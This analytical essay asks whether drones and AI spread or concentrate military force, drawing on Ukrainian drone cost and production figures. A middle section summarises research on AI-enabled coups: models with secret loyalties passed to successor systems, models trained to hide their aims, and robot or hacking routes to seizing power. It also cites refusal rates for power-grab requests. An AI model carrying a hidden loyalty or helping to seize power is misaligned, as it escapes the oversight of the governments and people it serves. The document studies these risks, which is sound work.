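These studies are about large aircraft. Calcara and colleagues looked at drones with a take-off weight above 600 kilograms, whereas an FPV drone weighs a few kilograms. In a companion paper, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), they excluded the smallest drones, which they thought could have tactical effects at most because of their short range and light payload.

Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers before the full-scale invasion, and Mandle estimates that it could make 4 million drones a year by early 2025. Whatever stopped France from building a Reaper evidently does not stop a country with engineers and access to imported parts from building a weapon this simple. The organisational threshold is harder to dismiss. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* points out that both armies had years of experience with small armed drones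 before February 2022, so neither started from nothing.

Mandle argues that the hider-finder competition also applies to small drones. According to reports Mandle cites, most FPV strikes on armoured vehicles hit vehicles that mines or missiles had already stopped, and FPV drones destroyed only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles. Mandle expected countermeasures to weaken small drones further unless the drones became fully autonomous.

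That condition is now closer to being met. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in late 2024 and early 2025, came away "a bit disillusioned" and complained that standard FPV drones were very easy to jam. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), which quotes him, reports that autonomous attack drones were heavily attacking Russian supply lines by July 2026. The claim that infantry must still take ground has also weakened. Ukrainian ground robots now carry out thousands of missions a month, and the Hoover Institution reports that forces increasingly use armed ones to take and hold positions.

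Air defences have not contained the longer-range drones either. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) describes how Ukrainian strikes on refineries and transport at least a hundred kilometres behind the front forced Russia to begin overhauling its defences. The Russian defence minister promised an integrated, layered system for the whole country by November. Calcara and colleagues could reply that their theory prescribes exactly such a system. Still, Ukraine, the weaker country, had got through the defences of a state that exports air defence systems, which their three cases would not lead one to expect.

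Other sceptics accept that small drones are deadly but attribute this to the weakness of the army facing them. Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer, and Jason LeVay, who teaches at the Army's staff college, once saw drones as a revolution, in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones* (War on the Rocks, May 2025). They revised their view in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026). Knights dominated medieval battlefields, they argue, because after Rome's institutions collapsed nobody could train infantry to stand firm against a charge. Swiss pikemen later ended that dominance without any new weapon. Drones likewise thrive in Ukraine, in their view, because Russia's army cannot coordinate infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft well enough to move. Its soldiers sit in fixed positions, and the drone crews hunting them are fairly safe. An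 army that could manoeuvre would drive the crews out of their launch sites.

Salinas and LeVay changed their minds after Salinas had been reading military history for his doctoral exams, and they say nothing new in Ukraine prompted the change. They also admit they may have judged Russia too harshly. A bigger difficulty is that cause and effect could run the other way, with armies standing still because drones kill whatever moves. Davis, who thinks the sceptics miss the real change, quotes the researcher Jack Watling asking how troops can reach the enemy and still be fit to fight. Even the Modern War Institute's *Drones Are Not the Future of War* accepts that drones have made movement in the open far more dangerous, although it compares them to the machine gun, which armies eventually overcame with the tank.

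The timing partly supports Salinas and LeVay. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, large-scale manoeuvre ended in mid-2023, after both armies had suffered catastrophic losses among their armoured and elite units. In December 2023, Ukraine announced its plan to build a million drones. The front seems to have frozen before this build-up, though drones have probably helped to keep it frozen.

Even if Salinas and LeVay are right, their argument applies more to great armies than to armed groups. Few cartels or insurgencies face an enemy that can manoeuvre in the way the two have in mind, and many face police stations and garrisons, which stay where they are. Salinas and LeVay partly concede this, writing that guerrillas can hide drones around a town and use them to harass an occupying army at little cost. Such harassment threatens the army's endurance even if it cannot win a battle.

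### Rich groups and organised groups

If organisation sets the threshold, a rich group with no workshop, no training and commanders who distrust technicians should stockpile drones but carry out only occasional strikes. A poorer group with experienced specialists, and leaders willing to rebuild units around them, should get far more from each dollar. A badly organised group that doubles its spending should see little change until it has trained crews and people who can repair and adapt the drones, at which point its results should improve sharply.

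To test this fairly, researchers would have to judge a group's organisation before it acquired drones, for instance by how it trained recruits or maintained its other weapons. They would also have to separate what the group learned from what a patron lent it. Libya's government improved when Turkish specialists arrived. If groups could hire such people as easily as they buy motors, money could buy organisation too, and the sceptics' view would then be hard to distinguish from the view that coercive power scales smoothly with money.

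The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a new, rich group, with no veterans and no foreign patron, carrying out accurate strikes week after week within a few months of its first purchase.

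## The case that AI concentrates force in fewer hands

A third view holds that AI concentrates force instead of spreading it. Software that can replace a skilled pilot can also replace a soldier who might refuse an order, and a government can usually buy more of it than a cartel can. Supporters of this view make two separate arguments. The industrial argument is that force goes to the states with the most factories, sensors and data. The command argument is that it goes to whoever gives the machines their orders, who might be a president, a general or the head of a company.

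The industrial version is about the balance of power between countries, and the command version is about the balance between rulers and the people they rule. Either could be true without the other. For example, a country could win wars with its drones even if its generals still had to persuade thousands of people to launch them.

### Factories and batteries

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, made the industrial version of this argument in a 2025 Noahpinion post, *The future of war is the future of society*. As a country gets richer, soldiers become more expensive because they could earn more elsewhere and society puts a higher value on their lives, while machines tend to get cheaper. Smith therefore expects war to depend more on capital and on knowing how to apply AI. As a precedent, he cites the historian Paul Kennedy's observation that the countries that won wars in the gunpowder era tended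 to be the best at collecting taxes.

Smith thinks China is best placed for such a war. In a May 2026 sequel, which the economist Brad DeLong republished as *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, he points out that China makes almost all of the world's lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth electric motors. Sales of electric cars and electronics keep those factories busy in peacetime. A rival whose parts makers depend on peacetime military orders cannot keep nearly as many factories open. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Smith that Ukraine made 4 million FPV drones in 2025 and that China could make 4 billion.

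The Chinese figure is a rough guess from someone who sells drone software. If one side does have a thousandfold lead in resources, the ratio form of the contest success function gives it odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favor when m is 1. Even when m is 0.5, a value that helps the weaker side, the odds are about 32 to 1.

However, China doesn't control who uses the batteries and motors it makes as long as its factories sell them to anyone. The factories' scale lowers the price for a cartel as well as for the Chinese army. Smith is also writing about wars between states. China's lead could matter enormously to Taiwan but make almost no difference to a mayor whom a gang is threatening with six drones.

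### Battlefield data

*LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a 2026 newsletter essay from the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative, makes a similar argument about data. The initiative is a student group at Carnegie Mellon University and is not part of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

The essay acknowledges that AI has so far helped weaker armies. One Ukrainian module that gives an FPV drone terminal guidance costs $150 to $620. But the essay predicts that drones will next carry large language models, which would plan the whole mission and direct the drone's vision and navigation software. One person could then command a swarm in ordinary language.

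A model of this kind is only as good as its information about the battlefield, which the essay calls "context". The United States collects it from satellites, F-35 jets and its intelligence agencies. In 2024 Maven, a program that combines military data, was drawing on 179 live feeds. China is building a network of its own, and smaller powers largely lack one. The essay gives the example of American strikes on Iran, where sending data out of the country, processing it and sending back an order to fire could take hours. Drones already overhead, with a model on board, might plan and carry out the same strike in minutes.

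That speed would help most against moving targets, such as missile launchers. Someone who wants to threaten a refinery or a police chief's house needs only an address. Good sensors also haven't always protected the armies that own them. Smith quotes a news report on Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. A team of about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in roughly half a day. The NATO troops had parked tents and vehicles in the open, so the result may reflect their inexperience more than the drones' capabilities. Smith thinks only Ukraine and Russia know at first hand how to fight a modern drone war. If drone software learns mainly from recordings of drone combat, those two countries, rather than the superpowers, may also have the best data.

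### Why rulers have needed soldiers

Smith had made the command argument years earlier in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, a Quartz essay he dates to 2013. He called the centuries since the Middle Ages the Age of the Gun. Because a farmer could learn to shoot in a couple of weeks, he argued, military success came to depend on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, and even Stalin and Mao needed popular support. Once robot armies cost less than infantry, a few "Robot Lords" could suppress everyone else regardless of public opinion. Smith compared them to governments that live off oil and so depend less on their people's work. He was less certain about the history, and allowed that the printing press or capitalism, rather than the gun, might have liberated people.

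In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Ticchi and Vindigni argue that a ruling elite may give conscripts the vote to make them fight hard. In their account, a mass army is effective only if its soldiers have something to gain, and soldiers may not believe a promise to redistribute income after the war. The vote makes that promise credible because it lets them enforce it. Alesina, Reich and Riboni make a related argument in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They suggest that once states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, elites began to provide public goods and took less for themselves.

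Mass armies depended on technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies mostly lived off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war. There was no comparable jump after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the nation in arms. Armies shrank after 1970, as cruise missiles made accurate long-range strikes possible. Onorato and colleagues are less sure of the missile result, since countries that wanted smaller armies for other reasons may have been the ones that acquired missiles. If it holds, precision weapons were reducing the need for soldiers decades before drones used AI.

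The link between soldiers and votes is narrower than these theories suggest. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) examined 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and found 47 occasions when a government extended it to more classes of people. Conscription made an extension to men more likely, but only during wars. This timing suggests a bargain, in which governments gave men the vote while they needed them to fight. If governments had instead feared armed veterans, reform should have come mainly after the soldiers returned home. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms.

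People do not necessarily lose their rights once a state stops needing them as soldiers. Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago and kept universal suffrage. Voters can use their votes to defend that right, and both countries still need some soldiers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Universal Conscription as Technology Policy* nevertheless proposes bringing back conscription, partly to involve more of the public in decisions about war as technology reduces the number of people who fight.

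Ingesson and colleagues also found no sign that conscript armies protect democracies from coups. This finding has limited bearing on the command argument because the study compared conscripts with volunteers, both of whom can refuse an order, and could not test an army with almost no people in it.

### How a small group could take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the command version of this argument most fully in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

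In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how much a coup depends on which side soldiers expect to win. Few soldiers want to fight their own countrymen, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement becomes true. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest do not know what their comrades think. Loyalty therefore has a strict threshold, because convincing slightly more soldiers can turn a plot that would have ended in arrests into one that brings over the whole army.

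Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. One is for AI systems to be openly loyal to a single leader. If a government replaced soldiers with robots during a crisis and trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. Davidson thinks it might be legal today to program American military robots simply to obey the president.

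Another danger is AI with a secret loyalty to one person. A chief executive who has replaced a company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. An army might then buy weapons with the loyalty already built in. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but in early 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect. Davidson's arithmetic for coups applies here too. A plot could succeed in a constitutional crisis if a tenth of the machines obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing.

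The remaining danger is that a few people get exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan a political campaign, design weapons or break into an army's machines. Access could narrow because only a few companies can afford to train the best systems. It could narrow further inside those companies if AI replaces the researchers who now use those systems. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, since an auditor with weaker AI might not find a hidden loyalty.

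Most of these routes require a state to automate much of its army first, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a non-state actor could build an automated force from scratch. Today, building a private army would take many people and a long time, and somebody would notice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital.

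Force of this kind can hardly be bought by the unit. The company needs better AI than its government has and an industrial base to match, and a cartel with a billion dollars could not buy a thousandth of that advantage. If this route exists, the cost curve has an enormous step near the top.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI far more capable than that of early 2025. It outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. AI has since come closest to this level in hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum the following month, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, argues that this makes a coup by hacking look more like a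 near-term threat. But a coup by hacking can succeed only if the country's army has widely deployed autonomous weapons, and robots that can replace soldiers at every task remain much further off than software that can break into a network.

### Who gains when money replaces people

The command version and the view that force can now be bought by the unit both rest on the premise that money can replace people. Cronin and Goxho mostly have in mind small groups that could not train or equip enough fighters, while Forethought is worried about leaders who have plenty of soldiers but cannot make them obey every order.

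Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would most help the rulers who spend the most on soldiers who would refuse their orders. A president whose 200,000 soldiers would refuse to arrest the legislature has an army that is almost useless for that purpose, however large its budget. Machines would give the president a usable army against the legislature for the first time. A warlord who pays 500 gunmen would gain less, because his men already threaten whoever he tells them to as long as he pays. Machines would save him some wages and some worry about betrayal.

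The contest success functions also suggest that cheaper weapons don't necessarily help the weaker side. If a dollar buys twice as much force for both sides, nobody's chances change in the ratio form, because the ratio stays the same. A small group gains in that form only if the price of force falls further for it than for its enemy. In the difference form, the weaker side does worse when both forces double. With k at 0.02, its share falls from 0.27 to 0.12 when 50 against 100 becomes 100 against 200.

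Horowitz and others who see precision spreading can argue that this has already happened, since the strongest states had accurate weapons long before anyone else. Supporters of the command version can answer that the larger fall will come when rulers no longer have to buy or earn obedience. If they are right, insecure rulers should want to automate the forces that protect them at home, such as palace guards and riot police. Ukraine's use of drones and ground robots is little evidence either way, because the danger at the front and a shortage of infantry are enough to explain it.

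### Mechanics, suppliers and software

An army of machines still depends on people. In late 2025 the military analyst Michael Kofman, quoted in Noahpinion, reported that most Ukrainian units had a platoon, company or battalion of ground robots, which took more skill and training to use. Casualties had shifted from infantry towards drone operators and supply troops. DeLong, who thinks Smith is "more than half-right", adds that a long war between two drone armies would depend on repair as well as batteries and chips, and that victory would still require someone or something to occupy the ground.

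Mechanics can refuse to work, but their refusal is a weaker check than a soldier's. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what the order means and can stop the shot by refusing, while the mechanic who charged the drone the night before may know nothing about the crowd. A coup can also be over in a day, before missed repairs have much effect. Mechanics may therefore do little to stop someone from seizing power, but more to stop them from keeping it. The robots Forethought describes would eventually do this work too, but that again assumes machines far more capable than today's.

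A warlord who replaces 500 gunmen with drones depends less on the gunmen and more on whoever sells the parts and updates the software. If one gunman leaves, the warlord can hire another, but if the only supplier stops selling, the whole force runs down. With the most advanced AI, the supplier may be a single company. Anthropic, for example, chose which organisations could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, anyone plotting a coup would probably try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate the company that controls access. There would still be a loyalty threshold, but it would depend on a few executives and engineers instead of thousands of soldiers.

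The software might also refuse. *PowerBench* (2026) tested how language models respond to requests that would shift power from one party to another. The models refused 23.6 per cent of requests for help with a power grab. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 per cent for the most compliant model to 35.2 per cent for the least, so a plotter who can choose between models could use one that rarely refuses. The models were answering written requests, not controlling weapons, and a drone's guidance program has no information about whose house it is flying into. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can allow the kind of human disobedience that has helped to prevent nuclear war. It suggests that countries might even want their enemies' weapons to stay under human control.

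Replacing soldiers with obedient machines may make a ruler safer from mutiny but more vulnerable to hacking. Machines that run the same software may share the same flaws, so one break-in could disable many of them or turn them against their owner. To turn a human army, a rival has to win soldiers over in groups, and some will report the attempt.

Forethought's proposed safeguards would restore some of the old obstacles. Military AI would follow the law even when a commander ordered otherwise. Armies would buy it from several independent developers, so that no single company could build a loyalty into all of it. No one person could command enough machines to stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these rules, and that it is hard to say what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about the law. The rules are also meant for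 democratic governments and the companies that supply them, and a warlord would have no reason to adopt them.

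## What drone force costs at each scale: the figures from Ukraine

Ukraine is the best source of real data on what drone force costs at different scales. Since 2022 it has bought millions of drones of almost every kind, and its ministries, donors and manufacturers publish a surprising amount about prices and quantities. Most of these sources have a stake in the numbers, because officials quote them when asking allies for money and manufacturers need orders. The figures can show how cost changes with scale, but probably not the exact cost at each scale.

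### What each kind of drone costs

A basic FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. Fibre-optic versions cost more, and the government made their contract prices adjustable after optical fibre became much more expensive worldwide, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). Interceptors, which destroy other drones, cost several times as much as an FPV. Just Security gives a price of about $2,500 for one Ukrainian interceptor, the Sting, while Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $3,000 to $5,000 for interceptors.

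Bombers are larger drones that drop explosives and fly home. They cost thousands of dollars, but the buyer can spread that cost over every flight a bomber survives. A $10,000 bomber that survived 25 flights would cost $400 a flight, about the same as an FPV.

Prices vary most among long-range attack drones. Just Security puts the most expensive Ukrainian ones at $400,000. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine’s Drone Economy* puts the Russian-built Shahed at about $70,000 in 2025, down from $200,000 in 2022 but more than the Iranian original. Over the same period, the factory at Alabuga raised its output to more than 5,500 a month. A buyer that can use a whole factory's output can apparently cut the price it pays by about two-thirds, which helps states more than gangs.

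Destroying a target usually costs more than the price of one drone. *Game of drones*, a study from the Warsaw think tank OSW, estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target. At $400 a drone, each destroyed target therefore takes $1,000 to $2,000 worth of FPVs on average. That is very little to spend on destroying a vehicle, but rather a lot for a gang that wants to frighten one shopkeeper.

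### How many drones Ukraine makes

| Year | All military drones | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no figure | 3,000–5,000 |
| 2023 | 800,000 | no figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | about 3 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | capacity for over 8 million |

The totals come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, which quotes a deputy defence minister for the 2026 plan. The FPV figures for 2022 and 2025 come from Just Security, and the 2024 figure comes from Grey Dynamics. The capacity figure comes from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

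Ukraine has the capacity to make 8 million FPVs, more than the 7 million drones of all kinds that the government planned to make. By Grey Dynamics' count, Ukrainian manufacturers used only 37 per cent of their capacity in 2024, because the state could not afford to buy more. For Ukraine as a whole, money therefore limits the number of drones more than factory capacity does, which is what we would expect if force can be bought by the unit.

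Ukrainian officials do not always separate what factories make from what they could make. In June 2026 a senior defence official said that 4 million drones a year was nowhere near enough and that allied help could raise the number to 20 million (Korshak 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). Six weeks later President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year and could reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The 4 million figure matches output in 2025, so the two men may have been describing different years. But Denys Shmyhal, a minister, had already said in an appeal for $4 billion that Ukraine could produce 10 million drones in 2026 if its partners paid (UNN, *Ukraine needs more drones to hold the front line*). Zelensky's figure may therefore include drones that nobody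 has ordered.

Counts of manufacturers also vary. A study for investors by the KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, found at least 150 companies active in 2025. Just Security and Grey Dynamics both report more than 500. According to OSW, 463 new companies registered in the aircraft industry between 2022 and April 2025. Many of them may have produced little or nothing, which could explain the gap.

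Ukrainian officials credit drones with most of the damage to Russia's army. The National Security and Defense Council attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPVs alone. OSW cites estimates that drones of all kinds cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties and destroy nearly 85 per cent of targets at the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister who was calling for an "Army of Robots", put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that drones' share is rising. Any count that relies on video also favours drones, because they film their own hits and artillery shells don't. The FPV's share may be much lower for armoured vehicles, where reports cited by Mandle put it at 10 to 15 per cent.

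### The 30 billion euro figure

One circulating figure puts Ukraine's 2026 drone purchases at 9 million for about €30 billion, or about €3,300 each, which is more than eight times the price of an FPV drone. No original source is known for the figure, and it looks like a combination of two separate numbers.

The €30 billion is close to the €28.3 billion that the European Commission (2026) proposed for Ukraine's defence industry that year. This money also pays for other weapons. EEAS's *Commission disburses another €3.47 billion to Ukraine* lists missiles, air defence and fighter jets after drones. The 9 million matches the top of the range given by Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, who said in March 2026 that Russia was ready to use between seven and nine million drones that year (RBC-Ukraine, *Up to 9 million drones*). If this reconstruction is right, someone divided European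 money for Ukrainian weapons of every kind by the number of Russian drones.

Kubilius later said that drones made up 31 per cent of Ukraine's weapons needs at the start of 2026 and would reach 62 per cent in 2027 (Билык, 2026, *20 миллионов дронов*). If 31 per cent of the EU's money went on drones, that would be about €8.8 billion.

Better averages are about half of €3,300. In 2024 the Ukrainian government contracted for 1.6 million drones for 114 billion hryvnias, according to OSW, or about $1,700 each. The KSE Institute estimates that the industry produced $6.3 billion worth of drones in 2025. Dividing that by 4 million drones gives about $1,600 each. This second average may be too low, because the institute's estimate leaves out drones that brigades build themselves, while the count of 4 million may include some of them.

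OSW also reports a drone budget of about $18.5 billion for 2025, which would imply more than $4,000 for each of the 4.5 million drones it expected. But the budget is nearly three times the KSE Institute's estimate of the value of the industry's output, so it probably includes other weapons or money that never reached drone manufacturers.

An average of $1,600 is still four times the price of an FPV, but a small share of expensive drones could explain the difference. If 98 per cent of the drones cost $400 and 2 per cent cost $60,000, the average would be $1,592. That mix is plausible. According to Grey Dynamics, one company, Fire Point, makes more than 200 long-range drones a day. At that pace it would make about 73,000 a year, nearly 2 per cent of Ukraine's output in 2025.

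### The cost of a team

These prices leave out what it takes to use a drone. A pilot needs one person to prepare the explosives and another to find a target with a scout drone. The team also needs antennas, batteries, a vehicle and a workshop. Just Security reports that some Ukrainian brigades rework up to half the drones they receive before flying them. OSW counts more than 250 models in Ukraine's drone forces, each with its own quirks and spare parts.

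Suppose a team costs a fixed $100,000 to train and equip, plus $400 for each drone (both figures are invented). The average cost per drone is $400 plus $100,000 divided by the number of drones, so it falls quickly at first and then levels off near $400.

| Drones | Total spending | Average cost per drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $104,000 | $10,400 |
| 100 | $140,000 | $1,400 |
| 250 | $200,000 | $800 |
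| 1,000 | $500,000 | $500 |
| 10,000 | $4.1 million | $410 |

The average cost per drone falls steeply up to a few hundred drones and barely changes after the first thousand. It drops by $9,000 as a fleet grows from 10 drones to 100, but by only $90 as it grows from 1,000 to 10,000.

The first $100,000 buys no armed drones, so it is a strict threshold. Every $400 beyond that buys one drone. A group just above the threshold that raises its budget from $104,000 to $140,000 spends about a third more and gets ten times as many drones.

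In practice one team cannot fly 10,000 drones. If its limit is 1,000 a year, the next drone requires a second team and costs $100,400. Total cost then rises in steps, and the average cost per drone never falls below $500. These steps matter less to larger buyers. A country flying a million drones a year would need a thousand teams, and one more would add 0.02 per cent to its bill, so its costs would rise almost smoothly. A gang with a single team would need to find another $100,000 and another set of people it can trust before it could add a second.

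A Ukrainian brigade needs around 2,500 FPV drones a month, according to OSW. At $400 each, they cost about $12 million a year. In 1990, an armed group with $10 million could barely hire mercenaries for one failed raid. Today the same sum would buy a brigade's FPVs for ten months, but it would not cover the brigade's other costs.

A year's pay, food, housing and transport for one soldier in Russia's drone forces could easily cost as much as that soldier's share of the drones. Russia intends to have 101,000 people in its drone forces and to make more than 7 million FPVs in 2026, according to Ukrainian commanders quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). That is about 70 drones a year for each person, worth some $28,000. The true ratio is lower because other Russian units fly FPVs too.

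Drone teams also depend on the rest of an army. Ukraine's 2025 budget set aside at least $63 billion for defence, the Cyprus Mail (2025) reported, ten times the value of the drones its industry made that year. Much of the rest pays for infantry to hold ground, air defences to protect factories, and other wartime needs.

### How the money reaches a unit

Most of the money goes through the state. Its procurement agency contracted for about $8 billion of drones in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier and more than the whole industry produced in 2025. Part of this goes through an online marketplace called DOT-Chain Defence, where a combat unit picks the drones it wants and the agency pays. Drones in stock arrive in nine days on average, according to Euromaidan Press. Since January 2025 the defence ministry has also given brigades a combined $60 million a month to spend as their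 commanders see fit.

Foreign governments pay for much of the rest. Under what officials call the Danish model, donors pay Ukrainian manufacturers to supply Ukraine's forces. Grey Dynamics puts this funding at $6 billion in 2025, for weapons of all kinds. European countries gave about €1.6 billion specifically for drones in the first four months of 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Europe allocates nearly EUR 1.6B for drones for Ukraine*, which summarises Kiel Institute research. Babel, a Ukrainian news site, adds that Germany and Norway gave around €500 million each. At the end of June, the EU made a single payment of €3.9 billion for drones, according to EEAS's *Commission disburses €3.9 billion for drones*. Volunteers matter less now than early in the war, when their fundraising kept many drone units supplied and some of the drones came from home workshops.

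The most unusual channel is a reward scheme called e-Points. A unit films a strike, and once officials confirm it, the unit receives points to spend on equipment in an online catalogue of more than 4,000 products. By April 2026, 95 per cent of drone units were using the scheme. It recorded 819,737 confirmed strikes in 2025, or roughly one for every five drones Ukraine made that year. These included nearly 240,000 strikes on soldiers and 62,000 on vehicles.

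The e-Points scheme gets more attention than its budget would suggest. According to Grey Dynamics, in 2026 it had delivered 181,000 items worth $310 million, equal to about 4 per cent of the drone contracts signed in the first half of the year. Its data matters more than its money, because since March 2026 the defence ministry has used combat records, including those from e-Points, to rank drones by performance, and the General Staff uses the ranking to decide what to buy.

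Corruption and delays reduce the force Ukraine gets for its money. In August 2025 anti-corruption investigators uncovered a scheme in which officials and a member of parliament allegedly took kickbacks of up to 30 per cent on drone and jamming contracts. In December 2024 the government introduced certification rules to raise quality, but they slowed deliveries instead. Just Security reports that units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives. Two armies with the same budget could therefore have quite different amounts of force, even if both paid the same price per drone.

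### Did units with more money achieve more?

The closest available evidence comes from the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's military that includes some of its best-known drone units. According to Grey Dynamics, they make up 2 per cent of the armed forces and account for 35 per cent of confirmed destruction. Per person, that is about 26 times as much as the rest of the armed forces.

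Money cannot explain all of this. The rest of the armed forces includes cooks, medics and infantry, whose job is not to destroy things at a distance. The branch also took in five units that commanders had chosen because they were already the most effective. These units might have done well even with an ordinary budget.

The e-Points scheme makes it harder to tell whether more equipment leads to more hits, because units that hit more targets earn more points to spend on better drones. Equipment and hits would be strongly linked even if the extra equipment did nothing, since skilled units would have more of both. A fairer test would track brigades of similar quality after January 2025, when the ministry began sending them money directly, to see whether those that received more per soldier then hit more targets.

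There is some indirect evidence that extra drones are useful. OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPVs a month but needs about 2,500. If so, most brigades have the targets and pilots to use more drones than they have, and another thousand drones would mean more strikes. Commanders have a reason to ask for more than they can use, but the gap is so large that extra drones would go to waste only if commanders were exaggerating a great deal.

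### From 20 kilometres to 1,000

Ordinary FPVs launched from the front cannot reach a refinery 1,000 kilometres away, no matter how many are launched. OSW describes the zone in which Ukrainian drones were meant to stop all enemy movement as 10 to 15 kilometres deep. Long-range drones can fly more than 2,000 kilometres, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. Anyone who wants to threaten that refinery therefore faces a real threshold, because the first useful purchase is a drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars, along with a crew that can plan its route.

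The large jump in cost between FPVs and long-range drones is becoming several smaller ones as manufacturers build models with ranges in between. In late 2025 a deputy defence minister said Ukraine wanted to extend the zone from 20 to 100 kilometres, and the KSE Institute expects demand for these "middle strike" drones to grow.

Long-range drones may be getting cheaper too. Ukraine used six times as many in 2025 as in 2024, according to the security council, but the value of production rose to only 2.7 times its earlier level, according to the KSE Institute. Either the average price fell by more than half or many of the extra drones were cheap decoys. The council also says that every dollar spent on long-range strikes costs Russia about ten, but that figure includes indirect losses, which are easy to inflate.

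In June 2025 Ukraine hit distant targets without long-range drones. In an operation called Spiderweb, its agents launched 117 FPVs from inside Russia at five air bases. Just Security puts the cost of the drones at about $117,000 and says they damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft, which it values at over $7 billion. The $117,000 excludes the cost of the intelligence service that smuggled the drones into the country and hid them near the bases, although people often cite the operation as proof of how cheap such attacks have become. The service made up for the drones' short range, and few buyers could hire such an organisation at any price.

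Permission also used to be a threshold. Western governments restricted how far into Russia Ukraine could fire the missiles they supplied, which was one reason for Ukraine to build its own drones. According to *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* (Livingstone, 2026), in November 2026 Ukraine was planning to triple its deep strikes with European support, even though Washington had asked it to concentrate on the front and on mid-range targets. The United States could no longer stop the strikes by withholding consent. But Ukraine still needed outside money, and a buyer with only one patron would have had less room to refuse such a request.

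### When both sides buy more

Estimates of Russia's output disagree even more than those of Ukraine's. Russia's plan for more than 7 million FPVs in 2026 would be an increase of 3 million on the year before, according to Ukraine's General Staff. TechRadar quotes Ukrainian intelligence assessments that Russia makes only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds a year. Kubilius said in November, citing Ukrainian forecasts, that Russia would use about 10 million drones in 2026 and 20 million in 2027. He wants Europe to make more weapons, so high numbers help his case. The low estimate appeared alongside a Ukrainian appeal for $60 billion in support and investment, and the appeal stressed Ukraine's existing lead over Russia.

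In April the General Staff put the ratio of strike drones on the battlefield at 1.3 to 1 in Ukraine's favour. If drones were all that mattered, the ratio form of the contest success function would give Ukraine a 57 per cent chance of winning at m = 1 and 69 per cent at m = 3. Both countries may now be heading for 20 million drones a year. If both double their force, neither gains an advantage, but many more soldiers will die.

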